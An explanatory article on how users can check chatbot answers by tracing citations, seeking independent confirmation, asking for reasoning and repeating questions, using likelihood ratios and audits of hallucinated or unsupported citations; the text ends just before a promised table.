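# Checking Language Model Answers with Sources, Step-by-Step Reasoning and Repeated Questions

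## What a user can check, and how to tell whether a check works

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with such models, often to get answers to factual questions. Some of the answers are false, and a user cannot look inside the model to find out which. A user can, however, compare an answer with sources that do not depend on the chatbot, ask for the reasoning behind it, or ask the question again to see whether the answer changes. All three checks take time and miss some wrong answers, so a user needs a way to judge how much more to trust an answer that has passed one.

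### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual conversion, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets it out, is the softmax function:

probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then picks the next token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

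That last part holds in theory, but in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, both small models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced new text. Any change of wording counts here, so the figures overstate how often the substance changed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) relays one explanation, that hardware limits on arithmetic produce tiny numerical differences, which can tip a close choice between two tokens and make the texts diverge from there. The company Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), attributes most of the variation to server load, because providers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic.

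When a question is repeated, a model will give the same answer if it puts nearly all its probability on that answer, and varied answers if it spreads its probability across many. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

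### Why a false answer reads like a true one

Those three birthdays are hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a model that are false or have no support. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations by the patterns available in training data. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns that appear in millions of documents. A birthday follows no pattern, so if the data mention it once or never, nothing else in the data helps a model predict it. According to their theory, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts. The sentence giving the wrong date will still be well formed, because the training data contain plenty of examples of well-formed sentences.

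Later training does not fix this, and may make the tone worse. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), developers also tune models on the preferences of human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the confident tone comes partly from the raters' choices. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review user studies and warn that correct and hallucinated responses can both be fluent, confident and rhetorically coherent.

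### Where the checks come from and what they are for

Source triangulation means testing a claim against several sources that came to it independently. It comes from social science, where researchers compare evidence gathered in different ways, and from fact-checking. Chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from machine learning, means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used it to raise scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The self-consistency check means asking one model the same question several times and comparing the answers. It comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which sampled many lines of reasoning and kept the most common final answer.

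Both machine-learning papers measured success on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Neither tested whether a person could use the output to spot a mistake. Users picked up these techniques through vendors' advice. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* recommends having the model explain before answering and generating many outputs. Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an early help page, suggests asking its model Claude several times, on the grounds that hallucinations tend to differ from one output to the next. Anthropic's later page, *Reduce hallucinations*, covers all three approaches in some form: finding a supporting quotation for each claim, reviewing the reasoning when an answer looks wrong, and comparing repeated runs. People seem to rely most on outside evidence. When Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude courses how they check the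 model's work, they most often described verifying it against something outside the conversation, according to Anthropic's *discernment toolkit*.

A user might want any of three things from a check: a better answer, a warning that the present answer is wrong, or a more accurate sense of how much to trust it. A check can provide one of these without the others. For example, voting over repeated answers can improve accuracy on average, but the user still doesn't know whether the answer they received is wrong. Wang and colleagues noticed a related problem. The model assigned nearly equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so those probabilities did little to distinguish them.

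A user's trust in an answer can also change when its accuracy does not. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then redo the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as requests for sources, a step-by-step explanation or reasons the answer might be wrong. In 44 of the 47 repeated tasks, the person submitted the same answer. Confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. The reasons people gave for feeling surer included seeing sources and seeing ChatGPT repeat itself. The sample is tiny, and the paper offers the numbers only as context, but these prompts are roughly what a user would try at home.

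### Two ways to misplace trust

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting wrong answers and "underreliance" to mean rejecting right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance more broadly, as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities. Reducing only one of the two errors is easy. A user who rejects every answer never overrelies, but also gets no benefit from the chatbot.

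*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measures this trade-off. In one task, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, then read advice from GPT-4o and could revise their estimate. The researchers deleted the last line of the calculation for one randomly chosen group, so anyone who wanted the recommended number had to work it out. The table compares that group with people who saw the number outright. The model's answer counts as "right" if following it would have improved the person's own estimate, and any movement towards it counts as acceptance. The table leaves out cases where the person's estimate and the model's already roughly agreed.

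| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 91% → 67% | 85% → 57% (overreliance) |
| User rejects | 9% → 33% (underreliance) | 15% → 43% |

*Number shown → number hidden. Each column adds up to 100%.*

Overreliance fell by 28 points, but underreliance rose by 24. Bo and colleagues also divide the acceptance rate for good advice by the acceptance rate for bad advice. That ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.18, a change small enough to be due to chance. People accepted less advice, both good and bad, and there is little sign that they got better at telling the two apart. A designer imposed this extra work, but a user who is habitually suspicious could easily get the same result.

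Calibrated trust is high when an answer is likely to be right and low when it is not. Trusting or distrusting chatbots in general cannot achieve this. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and let them check its answers on the web. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out across all the questions.

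### The likelihood ratio

A check needs to come out differently for right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a check gives a certain result for right answers than for wrong ones. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers pass a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3.

The ratio tells a user how far to move, by a standard rule of probability:

odds after the check = odds before it × likelihood ratio

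Odds are the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A user who is 70% confident holds odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. A pass on a check with a ratio of 3 multiplies those odds by 3, to 7, which is a probability of 7/8, or 87.5%. Counts give the same result. Of 100 such answers, 63 of the 70 right ones pass and 9 of the 30 wrong ones pass, so 63 of the 72 passing answers are right. Of the 28 answers that fail, 7 are right, so a failure lowers confidence from 70% to 25%.

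If wrong answers pass almost as often as right ones, say 85% against 90%, the ratio of the two rates is 1.06, and a pass raises the user's confidence that the answer is right only from 70% to 71%. The 90% pass rate for right answers hardly matters, because nearly everything passes. Judging an answer by its polish is a check of this kind, because training makes both true and false answers polished. Repeating the question can be another, because when almost all of the model's probability is on one wrong answer, that answer will come back nearly every time, just as a right one would.

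Finding a fault in an answer can be much stronger evidence than finding none. For a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write explanations for 12 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Three of the wrong explanations contained contradictions, and none of the right ones did. In one, ChatGPT claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. On those counts, an explanation without a contradiction is only 1.33 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one (100% over 75%), so finding no contradiction raises a user's confidence in an answer from 70% to just 76%. Finding one is close to decisive evidence that the answer is wrong. Twenty-four explanations are too few to establish exact numbers, but this imbalance seems likely to be common among checks.

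The starting odds matter as much as the ratio, and they change as models improve. Yazan and colleagues had planned to take their questions from a public collection of badly answered ones, but found that current models got most of them right. If a user has good reason to be 95% confident in an answer, and the same check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a pass raises confidence to 98%. A failure lowers it only to 73%, so a user who rejects every answer that fails will mostly reject right ones.

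Users rarely know the pass rates of their own checks. Measuring them takes experiments on answers that researchers already know to be right or wrong, and many such experiments report a different measure. Some checks give a score instead of a pass or a failure, such as the share of repeated answers that agree. Researchers usually summarize these scores with the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The check in the worked example, with pass rates of 90% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones, has an AUROC of 0.80. That is about as good as semantic entropy, a well-known automated version of asking again that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of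 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 pairings of models and tasks.

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to pick out which answers are wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the average rate of being right, and a signal can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. For example, if a model is right on 75% of questions and gives every answer 75% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but you can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. The same is true of a person's trust, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures both properties in people as well as models. People's confidence in the answers was generally less well calibrated than the model's own, and it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matching the style of explanation to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps.

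When a confidence signal only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, a user who wants near-certainty has to give up many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives the example of a model with well-calibrated confidence that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting that error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means raising the odds that an answer is right from 3:1 to 19:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. The confidence signal can achieve this, but only by discarding more than half of the right answers.

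## Checking whether a cited page supports the answer

Many chatbots now search the web before answering and link to their sources. A user can open a link and check whether the page contains what the answer attributes to it. This tests the evidence offered for the answer, but the answer itself only indirectly, because a page that supports a claim may be wrong and a claim may be true even if the cited page never mentions it.

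### Checking claim by claim

The user starts by splitting the answer into claims, statements that could each be true or false separately. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million" contains two claims. The user then matches each claim to its citation, which is usually the next link in the text, though a link at the end of a paragraph may cover several sentences.

On the cited page, the user looks for the passage that should support the claim. Chatbots paraphrase, so the browser's search function works best with a number, a name or an unusual word. The user then checks whether the passage matches the claim in wording, scope, date and numbers. For example, the chatbot may have changed "may cause" to "causes", or applied a finding about adults in one country to everyone. Numbers should match in both their digits and what they count.

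Suppose a user asks how well chatbots handle the news and gets this answer:

Public broadcasters in 18 countries tested four AI assistants on questions about the news and found false information in 45% of the answers, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

The answer is made up for illustration, but the source it cites is real. All three sentences in the answer link to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC.

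| Claim | What the report contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters in 18 countries tested four assistants | 22 organizations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Supported |
| 45% of answers gave false information | 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind, including poor sourcing and missing context; 20% had a significant accuracy problem | Overstated |
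| This improved on an earlier 51% | The 51% covers BBC tests only, and the matching later figure is 37% | Wrong comparison |

Both percentages appear in the report, so a user who only searched for matching numbers would accept all three claims. The second claim misstates what the 45% counts. The third fails because, according to the foreword, the results from 22 organizations are not directly comparable with those of the BBC's first study. Its general point is still correct, since there was an improvement, but its figures need replacing. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, so the report is weak evidence about how assistants perform today.

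### How citations fail, and how to catch each failure

If a link does not open, the page may have disappeared or may never have existed. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, can help tell which. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, classed a broken link as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it held none. A user can also paste the address into the archive and, if there is a copy, check the claim against it. If there is none, the user can search for the title and author, since the page may have moved.

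A page with no archived copy may still be real, because the archive has not visited every page. An "access denied" message is even weaker evidence that a link was invented. Rao and colleagues found that 99.7% of the pages that returned this message to their automated requests opened in a real browser. Dead links are also common in work by people. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) cites earlier research in which a substantial share of web references in scholarly articles had decayed. Invented links can also harm the sites they point to. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found links to pages that had never existed on its site, and worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles.

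A working link can lead to a page that does not contain the claim. In the EBU tests, ChatGPT answered a question about China's exports with detailed figures, many of which appeared in neither of the two cited sources. Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". Users can usually spot them by searching the page for the figure or name. The supporting page is sometimes attached to a different sentence, so users should try the answer's other links before rejecting the claim. If the page is behind a paywall, the claim remains unchecked.

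An unsupported claim is harder to notice when the cited page contains a weaker or different statement, because the expected words are all there. Only reading the surrounding sentences will reveal the mismatch. For example, testers at the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site but answered that, according to the site, Musk had not done so, even though the site had not denied it.

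A cited page may support the claim word for word and still be outdated. When BBC testers asked Copilot about bird flu, its answer said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC page from 2006. The user needs to check the page's publication date and, if the page reports data, the date of the data. For prices, officeholders, laws and medical advice, even a page from last year may be too old.

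Some pages pass all of these tests and are still poor evidence. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity used a satirical column as a factual source about Tesla. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Judging adequacy often takes evidence from outside the page.

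### Where the citations come from

A model without web access can only produce references from its training. Author names, journal titles and web addresses follow patterns, so a made-up reference can look real, much like Kalai's false birthdays. Rao and colleagues recall the early case of *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

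Models still cite a few links from memory, even in products that search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts. Depending on the platform, between 0% and about 5% of the cited links came from outside the search results. Rao and colleagues found possible signs of the same problem in four OpenAI models with web search. About 110 of these models' links failed to load, and the archive had no record of any of them. By contrast, 65% of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had archived copies. This is consistent with the agent finding the links through a search index that still lists some deleted pages.

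Most links now come from retrieval, in which software finds relevant text before the model writes. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the common setup, in which the software divides documents into chunks and gives the model those that match the question. Retrieval makes invented references less likely because the model has real pages to cite. The model can still attach a claim to the wrong page or go beyond what the page supports, and the search may return an old page. A chunk can also leave out a qualification that appeared a paragraph earlier in the original.

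Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that compared this approach with citing during writing and found a trade-off between covering many claims and citing them correctly. A source added afterwards wasn't used to produce the claim, so the likely error is citing a real page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim.

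A user who sees only the link usually can't tell whether the model retrieved it or generated it from training. If a search step is visible, the model more likely retrieved the link, but a single answer can mix material from pages with material from the model's training.

### What audits of citations have found

Invented links are now a fairly small part of the problem. Rao and colleagues tested ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025, on 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed to load, including 3% to 13% that also had no archived copy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the worst figures. In the everyday conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, only 1% to 2% of links appeared to be invented.

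A user who sees that a cited page is on the right subject still knows little about whether it supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions, then used another model to compare each claim with the cited page. For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

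The audit may be somewhat harsh. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every preceding sentence without a citation, whether or not it was meant to cover them. The software also counted uncertain cases as failures. Counting partly supported claims as failures makes a large difference. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical publications by three models and found that 37% of the cited publications fully supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% did not support it. The last figure fell to 11% when a different model did the judging. By either count, partial support was far more common than no support, and it is also the failure that a quick look is most likely to miss.

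Amani and colleagues divided real answers, and answers they generated themselves, into separate claims. For 30% to 46% of all claims, the citation next to the claim supported it. Some of the other claims had no citation beside them, so not all of the rest had a wrong citation. Some claims were supported by a link elsewhere in the answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited, which a user could not easily find. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the system had retrieved.

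Those unsupported claims were also less accurate. When another model rated factual accuracy on a five-point scale, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 if the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 if only an uncited page did, and 2.84 if no retrieved page did. It is therefore worth searching further before discarding a claim that its own link doesn't support, because an uncited page may support it. These averages do not give a likelihood ratio, which requires separate pass rates for true and false claims.

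In the EBU study, journalists rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These figures are shares of whole answers, including answers with no sources, so they don't show how often a given link fails to support an answer. For example, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. The journalists worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, which gave them expertise but also a stake in the result. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the 2025 figures in July 2026, which suggests that no newer study had appeared by then.

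An earlier test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had a more alarming result, but on a different task. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, researchers gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They ran 1,600 queries, using ten articles from each of 20 publishers, according to Search Engine Land. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and Futurism reports error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Most users don't ask chatbots to trace excerpts, so these figures are weak evidence about the links in an ordinary answer. They do suggest that chatbots of that generation were unreliable at identifying where a quotation came from.

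Medical answers can also cite working links that don't fully support them. SourceCheckup, an evaluation that compared medical statements with their cited sources, found this even when the model used retrieval, according to *When fluency outpaces provenance*.

### Why longer research can make citations worse

Onweller and colleagues tested whether a report is more trustworthy when the system has consulted more sources. They varied the number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two models could make. The table shows the share of cited claims that the pages supported.

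| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Throughout, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic, so a reader who checked only those two things would not notice the decline. Two models are too few to establish how steep the decline usually is, and the gap between them is wide. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine more material.

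Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined where such errors arise in three open-source research systems. In these systems, one component summarizes pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The researchers compared sentences from each component with the material it had received. For components that summarized a single document, about 1% to 15% of sampled sentences contained errors. For the component of Nvidia's AI-Q that summarized all the documents from a search at once, 62% did.

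About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. The others were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a necessary source or using a note that had already lost its citation. In those cases the claim might match something the system had read, but the reader has no link to it. The percentages are rough, because the test covered only 20 research questions and its automated verdicts matched human ones on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. Still, both papers give a reason to check long reports more closely than short answers, and to start with sentences that combine several sources.

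### Interfaces that show the passage

Finding the passage is the slowest part of the procedure, and some software does it for the user. Anthropic's Citations API, a developer tool that Onweller and colleagues mention, returns the exact passage from the source document with each citation. The user still has to compare the passage with the claim.

People seem to respond to what they find in a source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave participants quiz answers with a button that opened the citation. When participants opened it, they adopted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. The pilot had only six participants. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but the results do not show whether opening the source helped people reject them.

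*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed interface for questions about scientific papers. The interface breaks both the answer and the papers into claims and matches them. When a user clicks a claim in the answer, a side panel highlights the matching claim from the paper and its evidence. The panel also lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted, which checking existing citations can't reveal.

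In the trial, 26 research staff at NASA edited two drafts that a model had written about Mars exploration papers, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface. Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail. Participants' reliance on the drafts hardly differed, at 0.73 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means leaving the text unchanged. They also rated PaperTrail less usable (4.48 against 5.05).

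This is weak evidence against showing passages, because the simpler interface also showed the paper's original text when participants clicked a highlighted sentence. The trial therefore tested whether a finer breakdown adds anything. Careful checking was difficult because participants had about 20 minutes per task and responses to new questions took around 90 seconds. More than half of them mentioned time pressure.

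Another problem is that the measure of reliance counts changed words, so someone who checked a correct draft and left it alone would score the same as someone who never checked it. One participant made no edits but questioned the system to verify its responses. Testing whether the interface helps people catch errors would require drafts with known mistakes and a count of how many people corrected them.

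PaperTrail's matching is also imperfect. In two tests of the step that extracts claims from scientific text, it recovered 62% and 88% of the claims in the reference sets. If the panel shows no match for a claim, the user still needs to open the paper, because the software may have missed the passage.

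## Looking for independent confirmation

A chatbot can cite a page accurately and still be wrong, because the page itself may be wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers that a new electric bicycle has a range of 150 km, and links to a cycling site that gives the same figure. If the site copied the figure from the manufacturer, the user still has only the manufacturer's claim. Finding the figure on five more sites won't help if they all copied it too.

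In source triangulation, the user leaves the cited page and looks up who runs it. They trace the claim back to whoever first made it and ask how that person or organization could know. Then they look for a source with separate access to the facts, such as a reviewer who rode the bicycle until the battery ran out.

### Three pages and one press release

Suppose the user starts out 70% confident in the range. As in the earlier worked example, suppose manufacturers issue a press release with a figure like this for 90% of the bicycles that achieve it and 30% of those that don't. A release then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the user's confidence to 87.5%. Out of 100 such claims, 72 appear in a release, and 63 of those are true.

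Three cycling sites reprint every release they receive, so the same 72 claims appear on all three, and a claim found on all three is no more likely to be true than one found on a single site. The likelihood ratios of independent sources multiply, so agreement among three reviewers who had tested the bicycles separately would be stronger evidence. At the same rates of 90% for true claims and 30% for false ones, all three reviewers would have confirmed about 51 of the 70 true claims and fewer than one of the 30 false ones.

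| What the user has found | Combined likelihood ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 70% |
| One reprint of the release | 3 | 87.5% |
| Three reprints | 3 | 87.5% |
| Three reprints and one independent test | 3 × 3 = 9 | 95.5% |
| Three independent tests | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 98.4% |

A user who mistakes the three reprints for independent sources will feel 98.4% sure of claims that are wrong one time in eight.

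Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates this mistake in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* with someone who tries to check a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. The picture also comes from memory, so it can't confirm anything unless the person has some way of testing it. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* summarizes the comparison that follows, with a person who buys several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. The extra copies confirm what the newspaper printed. Similarly, three reprints are good evidence that the manufacturer issued the release, but they provide no further evidence about the battery.

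### When agreement counts

Real sources are seldom perfect copies of each other or fully independent. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) worked out what a layperson can learn when one expert agrees with another. He starts with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add no support to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible the fourth time someone hears it if all four people are passing on the same story.

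For two sources X and Y that both assert a claim, the rules of probability give:

combined ratio = [P(X asserts it, if true) / P(X asserts it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

A blind follower always agrees, so the second bracket is 1/1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The result is the same if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". A website that reprints some releases without regard to whether they are true is one example, even if it rewrites them in its own words.

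Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may bypass X, as a second eyewitness or a separate experiment does. Or Y may start from X's reasons but examine them critically enough to have rejected a bad claim. For example, a journalist who starts from the press release but questions an engineer might publish 90% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones. Publication is then twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the user's confidence from 87.5% to 93.3%.

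Counting the pages on each side of a question is a poor way to settle it, because a small group of reliable sources that reached their views separately can outweigh a larger group that follows a few leaders. Specialists in one field tend to share influences, so even experts who have never met may be less independent than they look.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. An editor who copies selectively seems to be a hard case for the simple rule that copies add nothing. If the editor reprints releases only from manufacturers with honest records, a reprint is some evidence about the manufacturer. Goldman's formula can account for this, because such an editor reprints true claims more often than false ones. A user who knows nothing about how a site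 selects its material has no good reason to assume its editor is this careful.

### Lateral reading and SIFT

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its claim. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew identified the habit by comparing professional fact-checkers with historians and college students. The fact-checkers opened new browser tabs and searched for information about an unfamiliar site, often starting with Wikipedia. According to *Measuring what matters*, the historians and students often reached wrong conclusions because they judged sites by weak cues, such as appearance.

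*It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) gives an example of what the fact-checkers' habit can reveal. The International Life Sciences Institute has a dot-org address and describes itself as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health, but a few seconds of searching shows that large food companies back it. Funding can be informative, though it does not prove that a claim is false. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

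Mike Caulfield, who teaches information literacy, turned lateral reading into a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotations and images to their original context. According to *SIFT*, a page about the method from Check, Please!, it often takes under 30 seconds. For example, a user can investigate a site by searching for its address followed by the word "wikipedia".

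Tracing can take a little longer. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class that used Google's AI Mode, a search chatbot, to examine a claim that chocolate improves memory. AI Mode linked to a news page about the research, which linked to the journal article. The article's highlights mentioned flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate. The students would not have learned this by reading more news pages about chocolate and memory.

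Classroom trials suggest that people can learn these habits, but not perfectly. The largest trial here involved about 500 high school students in a Midwestern US city. Half received six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading, and half took their usual government course. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes the trial as cluster-randomized, meaning that groups of students, rather than individuals, were assigned at random. Andrews reports that the students who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites but still earned only half of the available points.

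*Measuring what matters* shows where students go wrong after such lessons. Before five hour-long lessons from one teacher, 8 of 109 responses (7%) showed an attempt to investigate who was behind a climate website with fossil-fuel funding. Afterwards, 67 did (61%). Some students learned that companies like Exxon Mobil gave the site money but wrongly concluded that this made it credible. The researchers were testing their assessment questions, not the lessons, so they had no comparison group, and the improvement may have other causes too.

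Lessons can also make people too suspicious. Check, Please! cites a 2025 study by Pimentel, Richey and colleagues in which teachers trained seventh and eighth graders to evaluate science information online. The students improved very little or got worse, because they became more sceptical of all news, including true news. The amount of practice may matter. Caulfield reports that the best SIFT courses he has seen had about seven hours of instruction, and that two 45-minute sessions had good but weaker effects.

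### Adapting the method to chatbots

All of these trials used websites. A user can look up the reputation of a website's owner, but a chatbot's answer may combine material from a dozen places. Some teachers apply SIFT to chatbots unchanged. In a class activity in Northeastern University's *SIFT Verification Method for GenAI Tools*, for example, students read a paragraph by ChatGPT, discuss whether they trust it and then learn SIFT's four moves.

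Caulfield long held that SIFT needed no special version for AI, but by late 2025 he was teaching one, and in 2026 he drafted a revision. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he argues that people now see most claims without a useful source attached and will soon find most links through language models. He compares checking the person who passed on a claim to asking a mail carrier for the evidence behind a flyer. His draft therefore starts with the claim and leaves most source checks for later.

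| SIFT | Draft of SIFT for AI |
|---|---|
| Stop before believing or sharing | Stop, and put the claim into the chatbot |
| Investigate the source | Investigate the evidence with follow-up questions |
| Find better coverage | Find better sources by asking for types that suit the question |
| Trace the claim to its original context | Track it down by opening the sources outside the chatbot |

For the second move, Caulfield recommends asking for the evidence for and against a claim. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he tried this follow-up on a social media post that blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. According to the answer, one busy Saturday of casual bowling could bring in about $60,000, more than a league brought in over a 36-week season. But many of the answer's citations were to Reddit, and Caulfield points out that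 the $60,000 figure might come from an anonymous user there, so he would trace it before relying on it.

He bases his support for follow-up questions on more than a thousand tests with AI Mode, which he graded with software he built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer on average. He has not published these tests, and he says he lacks the resources to try the new routine in classrooms. Better answers also would not show that users had become better at recognizing bad ones.

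The draft has a weakness if people stop early, as Caulfield says they may when they are merely curious. The first three moves all take place inside the chatbot, and only the last brings in outside evidence. A follow-up question can bring up new pages, but the same system selects and summarizes them, so its second answer is not an independent source. *Is the LLM response wrong* (Willison, 2025) relays an example in which AI Mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally got it wrong. Caulfield recommends the last move when the stakes are high, when the user plans to share the claim, or when the claim has stirred strong feelings.

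A list of sources can make the last move easier. Panke describes an earlier Caulfield tool, a long prompt called Deep Background. When the user types "source table", the chatbot produces an overview of the sources it used. Seeing the sources side by side helps the user notice when several of them lead back to one report. The user still needs to open the pages to be sure, because the table is a chatbot's output.

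### When searching raises belief in false claims

Searching the web to check a chatbot's answer can also mislead. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without an instruction to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to establish which were true. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the chance that people rated an article as true.

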